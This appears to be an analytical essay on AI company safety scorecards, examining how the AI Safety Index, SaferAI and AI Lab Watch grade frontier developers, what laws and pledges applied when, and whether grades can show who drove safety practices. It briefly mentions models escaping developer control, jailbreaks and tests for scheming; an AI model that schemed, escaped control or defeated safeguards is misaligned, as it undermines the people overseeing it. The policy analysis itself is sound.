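# AI company safety scorecards as evidence of who drove safety practice

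## What would a scorecard have to show to be evidence of who drove a safety practice?

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A scorecard is a published rating of several AI companies' safety practices against a common set of criteria. An indicator is a single item on which a scorecard collects evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. Some raters call these items criteria. Much of the evidence is self-disclosure, which is information a company provides about its own practices.

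Three scorecards matter most here. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (most recently in 2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates companies' written safety frameworks, using a method that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch alone, and at its launch he described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unfunded and unaffiliated.

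A company with a high mark for its framework looks like one that decided to be careful. Crediting the company on that basis is an attribution, a claim about which actor caused a safety practice to exist, to be adopted or to be kept. The Future of Life Institute makes such attributions itself in places. For each of three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek), it writes that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". That may well be right, but it is a causal claim and needs more support than a grade can give.

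### Origin, adoption and retention

Saying who drove a safety practice can mean any of three separate claims, and people who argue over whether industry or government deserves the credit often have different claims in mind.

Origin concerns who first devised the practice, which is fairly clear for safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, dates the concept to METR's own work in 2023 and the first company policy to September of that year. METR is describing its own history, but lawmakers agree that the frameworks came before their laws. California's legislature declared in its 2025 statute on frontier AI, SB 53, that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice (text reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025*,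 2025). New York's lawmakers used nearly the same words in the bill that the New York State Senate published. Safety frameworks therefore did not originate in an American statute or, by METR's account, at an AI company.

Adoption concerns why a given company took up the practice. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Their reasons may differ, so the first company's reasons are weak evidence of the twelfth's.

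Retention is about why the company keeps the practice. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A company covered by the law could not lawfully withdraw its framework today, even if it wrote it voluntarily in 2023. The law may therefore be why a company keeps a practice that it started for other reasons. But SB 53 leaves most of the content to the developer, who may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The reason a framework survives can therefore differ from the reason it stays strong.

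### Four rival explanations

For any practice that earns a point on a scorecard, at least four explanations compete.

A company may have adopted a safety practice because its managers or staff thought it worthwhile, and would have done so without being asked. A law in force may have required the practice. The legal minimum on an indicator is the least a company must do to obey the law that applies to it on a given date, and a company can receive a grade for doing only that much.

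A law may also change company practice before it applies, if companies adopt a measure because they expect the law (anticipatory compliance). Some early adopters may instead publish to persuade legislators that no statute is needed, or to give them a template for one. The company is then influencing the law. SB 53 looks like a case of this kind, at least in its effect, since the legislature made an existing company practice compulsory. In such a case, practice and statute resemble each other even if the statute changed nobody's behaviour.

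The remaining explanation is outside pressure without a statute, from governments, customers, investors, employees, campaigners or the publishers of scorecards. In October 2023, six leading AI companies released their safety policies on the same day because the UK government had asked them to, according to a review of company policies by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. Companies and legislators would both call the release voluntary, and it was in the sense that no law required it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty when broken, but one made at a government's request is poor evidence that the company would have made it unprompted.

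These explanations can be true at the same time, which makes the usual test of a cause hard to apply. The test is whether the practice would exist without the factor in question. If a company is willing to publish a framework and the law also requires it to, it would still publish if either factor were removed, so neither passes the test even though each would have been enough on its own.

Suppose a company called Alder publishes a safety framework in October 2023, when no statute requires one, and another, Birch, publishes its framework in December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 takes effect. A scorecard with an indicator for publishing a framework gives both full marks, so the grade doesn't show who drove either decision. Knowing the dates isn't enough to conclude that Alder acted voluntarily and Birch acted to comply with the law. Alder may have published because a minister asked it to,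 and Birch may have spent a year drafting a document it would have released anyway. Birch may even earn too little revenue for the statute's framework duty to apply to it. From January 2026, if both companies are large enough, both are under the same duty, so Alder's continued publication is no longer evidence of its own motives.

The point has an exact form. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the degree that it is more probable under the one than under the other. Write *G* for the full mark. Any company that publishes gets it, whatever the motive, so

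P(*G* | own choice) = P(*G* | law in force) = P(*G* | law expected) = P(*G* | outside pressure).

*G* is equally likely under each cause, so learning it should not change a reader's opinion about which one was responsible. A grade that also rewards quality could be a little more informative if companies that act only under compulsion tend to do the minimum. That tendency is plausible, but it would need evidence.

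### Laws and pledges by date

To do better than the bare grade, a reader needs to know what each company had promised or owed, and when.

| Measure | Kind | Whom it covers | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Pledge | Seven AI companies at first, eight more in September 2023 | 21 July 2023 |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI services | Law | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | 15 August 2023 |
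| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Pledge | Sixteen companies at first, four more later | May 2024 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Law | Providers that place such models on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market, 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement of those duties | Law | The same providers | 2 August 2026 |
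| California's SB 53 | Law | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers | January 2027; independent audits from 2028 |

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models did not change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces the points of the Act's timetable on prohibited practices and high-risk systems, but not the point on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of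 the EU AI Act*, revised after the amendment, still gives August 2025 for the general-purpose duties and August 2026 for their enforcement. The later deadline for older models also still applies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The extra duties apply to models that present systemic risks, which the Commission's notice, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), identifies as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies may sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply, but the duties apply whether or not they sign.

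The dates are simpler in the United States. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) confirms the January 2026 start date for SB 53. The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

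### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Dates are the easiest evidence to gather and the easiest to misuse. They can rule out some causes, since a framework from September 2023 cannot owe its adoption to a statute in force from 2026. But a practice that follows a law may still have other causes. The date a law takes effect is also not the only one that matters, because a California company could have expected a law well before SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the statute back to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 before convening a working group to try again. Anything a company adopted during that period could be anticipatory compliance.

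The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines drew near. The companies may have been anticipating new rules, or complying with rules already in force, since SB 53 and the EU's general-purpose rules both applied before the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. They may also have revised their frameworks because their models had become more dangerous. To tell which explanation is right, a reader would need the date of each change and the company's stated reason for it, which belong to the evidence behind a grade. Stein-Perlman, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, regards the AI Lab Watch scorecard mostly as a collection of information. That information is more useful than the scores for working out who drove a practice.

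The scorecard would next have to show whether a legal duty applied to the company, for the practice being scored, on the date in question. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to using third-party assessors. It does not require a bug bounty (a payment to outsiders who report flaws), so a point for a bug bounty cannot reflect a duty under SB 53. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is covered, because the 10²⁶ threshold depends on how much computing the company used in training. The statute lists "external verifiability" among the matters for California's Department of Technology to weigh when it reviews the definitions.

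For a year from August 2025, companies had duties under the EU's AI Act that the Commission had no power to enforce. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A burst of new safeguards just after August 2026 would suggest that the threat of fines had prompted companies to act. Its absence would be only weak evidence that the threat had no effect, because the Commission's AI Office had been holding compliance talks with providers all year and planned to continue them.

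A comparison company would provide stronger evidence than either dates or coverage. Ideally, the scorecard would cover two similar developers, only one of which is bound by the law. If the bound company adopts a practice when the duty starts and the other does not, the law is the likely cause. If both adopt it, the cause is probably something they share, although companies also copy rivals. Such pairs are scarce. The AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, so American companies that sell there have the same duties as Mistral, a French company. Mistral's poor grade therefore does not test the effect of European law, although the Future of Life Institute remarks on the "European dissonance" that Mistral came last while the EU leads in AI safety regulation.

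The Chinese companies make a better comparison, though a limited one. On the Institute's scale, which runs to 4.3, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87, Z.ai 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47. Chinese law could explain a minimum score common to all three, but it less plausibly explains the gap between DeepSeek and the other two, unless the rules apply differently to their services.

One could also compare how a company treats its older and newer models. Until August 2027, some EU duties apply to a provider's newer models but not its older ones. If the provider assesses risks just as thoroughly for both, the duties are unlikely to be the only reason for this thoroughness, though using one procedure for every model may just be cheaper.

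The most telling evidence, and the rarest, comes from what companies do when the law doesn't require a practice or stops requiring it. The closest example so far is the pledge to pause development unilaterally if models become too dangerous, a promise that no measure in the table legally requires. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided such pledges, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. All four companies still have safety frameworks, which California now requires large developers to publish. This contrast is what one would expect if law sustains the frameworks, but it is weak evidence. Pausing is a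 far greater burden on a company than publishing a document, and that difference alone could explain why the companies kept their frameworks but not their original pledges.

Removing an existing duty would give a cleaner test. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. If a challenge succeeded and the state duties fell, European law would still apply, so the fact that a company kept writing a framework would prove little. But SB 53 makes developers publish their frameworks, whereas the EU code, on Stelling and colleagues' account, has signatories supply them to the AI Office. A company that kept its full framework public after the state laws had gone would be doing something that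 neither state law nor the EU code required, and the remaining explanations would be its own choice, outside pressure or the expectation of another law.

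## How does the AI Safety Index grade companies?

The *AI Safety Index* bases its grades on expert opinion. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather evidence on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades without a scoring formula, and the Institute averages the grades into one score for each company. The current edition, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026 and covers evidence up to 3 June.

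### From evidence to a letter

The Institute looked for companies that had released the most capable models, or had done so in the past and were still investing in new ones. It judged capability partly from the rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company among the nine, so leaving it out would have broken that rule. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research. Mistral and DeepSeek, which have the two lowest scores in the index, may therefore have been included for reasons other than having a leading model.

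The indicators fall into six domains. Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities. Current Harms (9) covers how models behave on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, safety incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks (4) covers the companies' published policies, and Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Three of the four indicators in Governance and Accountability are about whistleblowing. Information Sharing (10) ranges from technical documentation to a company's stance on legislation. The indicators on safety incidents and military use are new, and the other 35 carry over from the previous edition.

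The Institute prepares a grading sheet for each domain. The sheet defines each indicator, explains why it matters, notes any relevant laws and standards as background, and describes what each company has done. Bug bounties, for example, are one of the six indicators in Risk Assessment. This indicator mainly covers flaws in how a model behaves, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and gives less weight to ordinary software bugs. According to the sheet, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak through a private programme. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards on biological risks, and Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products. Meta's programme covers only privacy and security, and xAI's excludes model behaviour. The Institute found no public programme for the other four companies.

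A reviewer reads these entries alongside the other five indicators in the domain and then gives each company a single letter grade, with no set number of points for any entry. On the sheet's scale for Risk Assessment, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. The standards are absolute, so all nine companies could fail. But each grade combines several conditions, and a company may meet only some of them. A developer with rigorous internal tests and no outside review partly fits the descriptions of both a B and a D, so the reviewer has to decide which grade to give.

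Two of the six Risk Assessment indicators barely separate the companies. The index lists all nine companies as "Not Mentioned" on independent review of safety evaluations. No company ran a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm) on the model under review, though Anthropic had run two on an earlier model. Differences in Risk Assessment grades must therefore come largely from the other four indicators.

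The seven reviewers are volunteers. David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell are university researchers in machine learning or computer science. Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Yi Zeng is the founding dean of an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. The Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, and reviewers may emphasise those they think most important.

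### Two rounds of averaging

The Institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ through 4.0 for an A down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It then averages twice:

domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades in the domain ÷ number of reviewers who graded it

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

The table gives the results. As a check, its last column shows the average of each company's six published domain grades, converted from letters back into numbers.

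| Company | Published score | Published letter | Average of the six domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.12 |

Anthropic's letters, in the order in which the domains appear above, are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. The check therefore runs

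(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55,

which is 0.11 below the published score. The gap doesn't mean that the Institute made a mistake. A domain score is an average of several reviewers' grades and usually falls between two letters, but the Institute publishes only the letter.

The index also seems to round down, giving a company a letter only when its score reaches that letter's full value. All nine published scores are higher than the average of the domain letters, whereas rounding to the nearest letter would tend to produce errors in both directions. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet its grade is C+, and xAI gets an F for a score only 0.05 short of a D-. If the index does round down, Anthropic's C+ in Risk Assessment could stand for anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. With the same uncertainty in all six domains,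 its overall score could be anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90. The published 2.66 falls within that range, but an outsider can't confirm it.

Rounding loses more detail at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral has five Fs and a D-. If every F were a zero, its overall score would be below 0.17, but the Institute reports 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have given Mistral better than an F in a domain where the table shows an F. Z.ai's place above Alibaba Cloud also depends on the unrounded scores, since Alibaba Cloud has the better letter grades.

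In this conversion, moving up from an F to a D- adds 0.7, about twice as much as any other single step, so a reviewer's decision to fail a company has an unusually large effect on the average.

### What the domain weights do

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains, so the average indicator counts for less in a domain with more indicators. Reviewers may weight the indicators within a domain as they like, but the average weight is 1/24 of the overall score (about 4.2%) for the four existential-safety indicators and 1/60 (about 1.7%) for the ten information-sharing indicators.

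| Domain | Indicators | Average share of the total per indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 1/36 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1/54 | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 1/24 | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 1/24 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 1/24 | B | C | C- | D+ |
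| Information Sharing | 10 | 1/60 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

An existential-safety indicator thus counts, on average, two and a half times as much as an information-sharing one. This ratio follows from the number of indicators in each domain, and the Institute does not justify it. The shares are also only averages, since a reviewer could base the whole existential-safety grade on a company's strategy and give no weight to its research.

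The domain weights affect some parts of the ranking more than others, but almost any set of weights would keep Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in that order. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. The main exception is that a very heavy weight on Risk Assessment could put OpenAI first. The top three all have a C+ in that domain, but the Institute reports that OpenAI leads it, a difference hidden in the decimals behind the letter grades.

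The order of the lower-ranked companies depends on whether the Current Harms domain is counted. Without it, xAI's grades average 0.54, ahead of Alibaba Cloud at 0.48 and Z.ai at 0.34, but with it xAI falls behind both. xAI's F in that domain reflects reports that its Grok chatbot generated sexualised images of people, including children, on a very large scale.

The reviewers explained some of the top companies' grades. They credited OpenAI with the broadest coverage of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research autonomously. In Information Sharing, Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (standing instructions the model receives before any user input) and a specification of how its models should behave. Existential Safety is the weakest domain across the industry. The reviewers found that even the top three companies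 had "no explicit safety strategy" but placed them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers.

### Practice, promises and opinions

A company's letter grade in a domain can combine what it has done, what it has promised and what views it holds. Using the grade to judge who drove a safety practice requires separating these, because a company may not have put its promises or views into practice.

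Risk Assessment is the domain closest to practice. The Institute says it grades assessments that companies have carried out, not stated commitments. Current Harms is also largely about conduct and results. Four of its nine indicators are sets of benchmark scores, which measure a model's behavior regardless of what its developer says about it. The others cover matters such as watermarking, the use of customers' conversations for training, and the company's response when its products cause harm. Meta's Muse Spark model had no results on the four benchmark sets, so Meta's D- must depend on the other five indicators, while another company's grade might depend mainly on benchmarks.

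The Safety Frameworks domain grades what companies promise to do. Its four indicators cover how well a document identifies risks, sets thresholds, plans safeguards and assigns responsibility, so a well-written framework can score highly even if the company applies it badly. The domain also gives some credit to companies that have no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, which the Institute attributes to their general safety commitments and dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral received Fs, although they have also signed commitments.

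The Governance and Accountability domain covers both what companies promise and what they do. Its indicators include whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Meta did reasonably well on policy quality, but reviewers marked it down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and its D+ reflects both findings. The Existential Safety domain also mixes promises with conduct, since it covers a company's stated strategy, its published research, and its monitoring of models in internal use.

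Three indicators in Information Sharing cover opinions or political positions. One records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Another records whether the company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and the third covers the company's dealings with lawmakers. None of these measures a safeguard, and a company could test its models rigorously and still think a ban is unwise. The best argument for including them is that a company that lobbies against safety rules may weaken safety well beyond its own products. Reviewers also saw a gap between the public warnings of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's conduct in policy debates, which the warnings alone would not reveal.

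At average weights, the three indicators together make up 5% of the overall score, so a company can gain at most about 0.2 points from them. That is less than the gap between any two of the top four companies. Another indicator in the same domain gives companies credit for answering the Institute's own survey.

A company's political positions are still evidence of its motives. A company that supported a safety bill before it became law looks more like a willing adopter than one that fought it. The Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI first opposed California's SB 53 and later claimed it as an example of "reverse federalism", and that it changed its position on Illinois legislation within a month. Those facts would help a reader work out why OpenAI follows a practice that both states now require, but the reader can't learn them from OpenAI's B- for Information Sharing.

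### Can anyone reproduce the grades?

The grading sheets are public, so a different panel could grade the same evidence and compare results. Checking this panel's work is harder because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and its description of the method doesn't give the number of reviewers for each domain. A domain score of 2.0, which appears as a C, could come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from one A, one C and one F, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or seriously disagreed.

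One reviewer's grade can change a company's overall letter when its score is near a boundary. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. If only two reviewers graded one of the domains, and one had raised OpenAI by a single step of 0.3, its overall score would have risen by 0.3 ÷ (2 × 6) = 0.025, enough for a C+. In a domain with five reviewers, the same step would change the score by 0.01, which is the published gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Differences that small shouldn't be used to argue that one company is safer than another.

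Reviewers also choose their own weights, so two who agree on every fact can still give different grades. In Current Harms, the evidence on Anthropic includes strong benchmark results and firm limits on domestic surveillance, but also what the panel called "questionable military engagements", among them a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's B- in this domain depends on how reviewers weighed these against each other. Reviewers also treated missing evidence differently. Where companies had disclosed little about governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

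The Institute acknowledges the tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping their grades consistent. There is a fair argument for not fixing the weights, since fixed weights would also reflect somebody's judgement, and a simple weighted sum can't treat one grave failure as disqualifying. Confidentiality may also make it easier for reviewers to be frank about companies that employ their colleagues and former students. But the lack of fixed weights and the confidentiality both make the index less useful for attribution. Suppose a company publishes a whistleblowing policy after a law requires one, and its governance grade then rises. Nobody outside the panel could tell how much of the rise came from the policy.

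### Inconsistencies in the report

The Summer 2026 report has several inconsistencies. Its results table gives OpenAI a C, but the text just above gives it a C+, probably because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is closest to a C+ but below the cutoff for one. Axios reported the grade as a C, which is consistent with how the Future of Life Institute graded every other company. The methodology summary refers to "eight companies" and then names nine. The Institute corrected this error on its website, but the grading scale there omits the pluses and minuses used in the report. The Institute also writes that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, which is true but odd, since the highest grade there is a D+.

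Those editing slips don't affect the substance, but problems in the evidence are more worrying because reviewers may have relied on it. The Institute's sheet on safety incidents lists survey answers under Alibaba Cloud, including a claim that the company had tested whether it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. But Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did return it and which the Institute praises elsewhere for its incident response. The two companies' scores differ by only 0.01, so a misplaced answer could have decided which one ranked higher.

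Another anomaly in the benchmark figures is Google DeepMind's listed average of 0.87 on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University. Its five scores are 0.87, 0.93, 0.00, 0.94 and 0.75, which average 0.70. The listed figure is the average without the zero, which is a score on a test of social bias, whereas the other companies' averages include all five tests. The zero may be a technical fault rather than a real result, in which case leaving it out was sensible, but the sheet has no note explaining this.

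The report also lists bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks among Meta's strengths, although the grading sheet describes Meta's programme as covering only privacy and security. The sheets sometimes describe different models from the same company. For xAI, they use Grok 4.1 for dangerous-capability tests, Grok 4.2 for privacy and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks. Outsiders can't tell whether any of this affected a grade, since reviewers could have spotted the errors or given the entries no weight.

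### The grader's own position

The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the debate. It has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several members of the panel share its concerns, according to Axios. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, called for "binding safety standards on everyone" in an interview for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for the index, told Krishan that corporate self-governance was inadequate by itself. Low grades support that argument. The Institute openly wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies.

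To guard against bias, the Institute has independent reviewers set the grades. It says it picked them for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest, and it leaves all the scoring to them, so staff can't mark down a company they dislike. This safeguard doesn't cover the earlier steps, in which the Institute chose the reviewers and the indicators, assembled the evidence, and explained why each indicator matters. A panel of severe graders would probably lower every company's score without changing the order much. The choice of reviewers therefore affects the finding that no company deserves better than a C+ more than it affects the finding that Anthropic is ahead of Mistral.

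Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone may download and whose safety controls customers can build themselves. One indicator does count against companies that release weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. A privacy indicator in the same domain counts in their favour, because customers can run open models on their own machines. Mistral also had the worst average on all four sets of safety benchmarks. Those results may partly reflect its policy of leaving controls to customers, but openness alone can't explain its F in Current Harms, since Z.ai also releases the weights of its leading model and received a C-.

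Krishan also asked about the pattern at the top of the ranking. Tegmark said the leading three might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest companies and have worked on it longest, but he declined to speculate further. The three companies share all of these traits, so their scores provide little evidence for one explanation over the other. xAI is also American and received an F, so nationality alone can't explain the ranking.

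## How do SaferAI and AI Lab Watch score companies, and why do the rankings differ?

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch (2025) publish their weights and the scores that make up each total, so an outsider can trace where a company gained or lost points much more easily than with the AI Safety Index. Both scorecards rank Anthropic first and xAI well behind, but Google DeepMind comes second on AI Lab Watch and below OpenAI, G42 and Meta in SaferAI's ratings.

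### SaferAI's criteria and scale

For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one and did so. SaferAI leaves out six other companies that made the promise but published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), instead of giving them zeros. A company can therefore avoid a low SaferAI score by not publishing a framework, whereas the AI Safety Index gave Mistral an F for not having one.

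SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents, including research papers and system cards (reports on a model's tests and behaviour). The team then narrowed the scope to frameworks alone, for three reasons. A framework is a standing commitment, while a system card may describe something the company did once. Using all public documents had also favoured companies that publish a lot over smaller ones. Finally, system cards vary in depth, even between models from the same developer.

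The criteria come from a proposal by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and others, who adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries built up their practices over decades, and Stelling and colleagues chose the benchmark knowing that AI companies would fall short of it. There are 65 criteria in four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it had reached the limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and security, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Each dimension counts for a quarter:

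overall score = (identification + analysis + treatment + governance) ÷ 4

Within a dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. When a company can reach the same goal in two ways, such as rigorous evaluation by its own staff or by outsiders, SaferAI counts only the better of the two for some criteria.

SaferAI gives each criterion one of seven scores. A framework scores 0% if it has nothing on the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive treatment and 100% for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thinks telling silence from a token mention takes more precision than grading the middle. In the middle, two careful readers who disagree by one step will be 25 points apart.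 On a criterion of average weight, that changes the overall score by 25 ÷ 65, or about 0.4 points.

SaferAI's raters read only companies' frameworks, so the score describes how well a company has written down its measures, even though SaferAI's scale uses the word "implementation". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier edition with the same number of criteria, likewise describes 100% as exemplary implementation.

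SaferAI gives lower marks for discretionary wording, so "we may consider" scores below "we will". It reasons that a framework should specify in advance how a company will respond to a danger, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan. Google DeepMind lost marks in this way. In version 2.0 of its framework, it promised to update its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. The rule is reasonable, but it can't distinguish a company that hedges because nobody knows which safeguard will work from one that wants to avoid a commitment. SaferAI partly allows for this by giving credit on some criteria for outside audits, which can hold a company to account even when its public promises are vague.

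### One criterion from checklist to score

One criterion is whether a company has defined, at least in words, its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. The checklist requires a clear statement for each type of risk. A company might express its tolerance as economic damage for cyberattacks and as deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario it will not allow.

Meta scored 75%, the highest mark, because it lists catastrophic outcomes in each area that it must try to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50%. It gives figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but doesn't specify how much risk of losing control of a model it would tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10%. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it states that it sets no criteria for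 accepting risks from misaligned models.

Meta's 75% is diluted when it is averaged with its scores on other criteria. Another criterion is whether a company's tolerance combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Meta scored 10% on this for expressing a hope that such measurement would improve, and no company scored higher. Almost every company scored 0% on the criteria about how it set its tolerance, such as whether it sought public input. Meta's combined score for setting a risk tolerance is therefore 22%, which is still the highest of the twelve companies. Its scores for measurable thresholds and for halting development bring the whole analysis dimension to 27%, and that dimension has a 25% weight in Meta's overall score of 21%.

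SaferAI published the score, the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can see the basis for any score they disagree with. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team repeated the process until few disagreements remained. One weakness is that the reviewers started from a colleague's score. Having two people score each framework separately would better show how often careful readers disagree.

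### Results for the twelve frameworks

The table gives the March 2026 results for the companies most relevant to the comparison. Of the other five, Amazon scored 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
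| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

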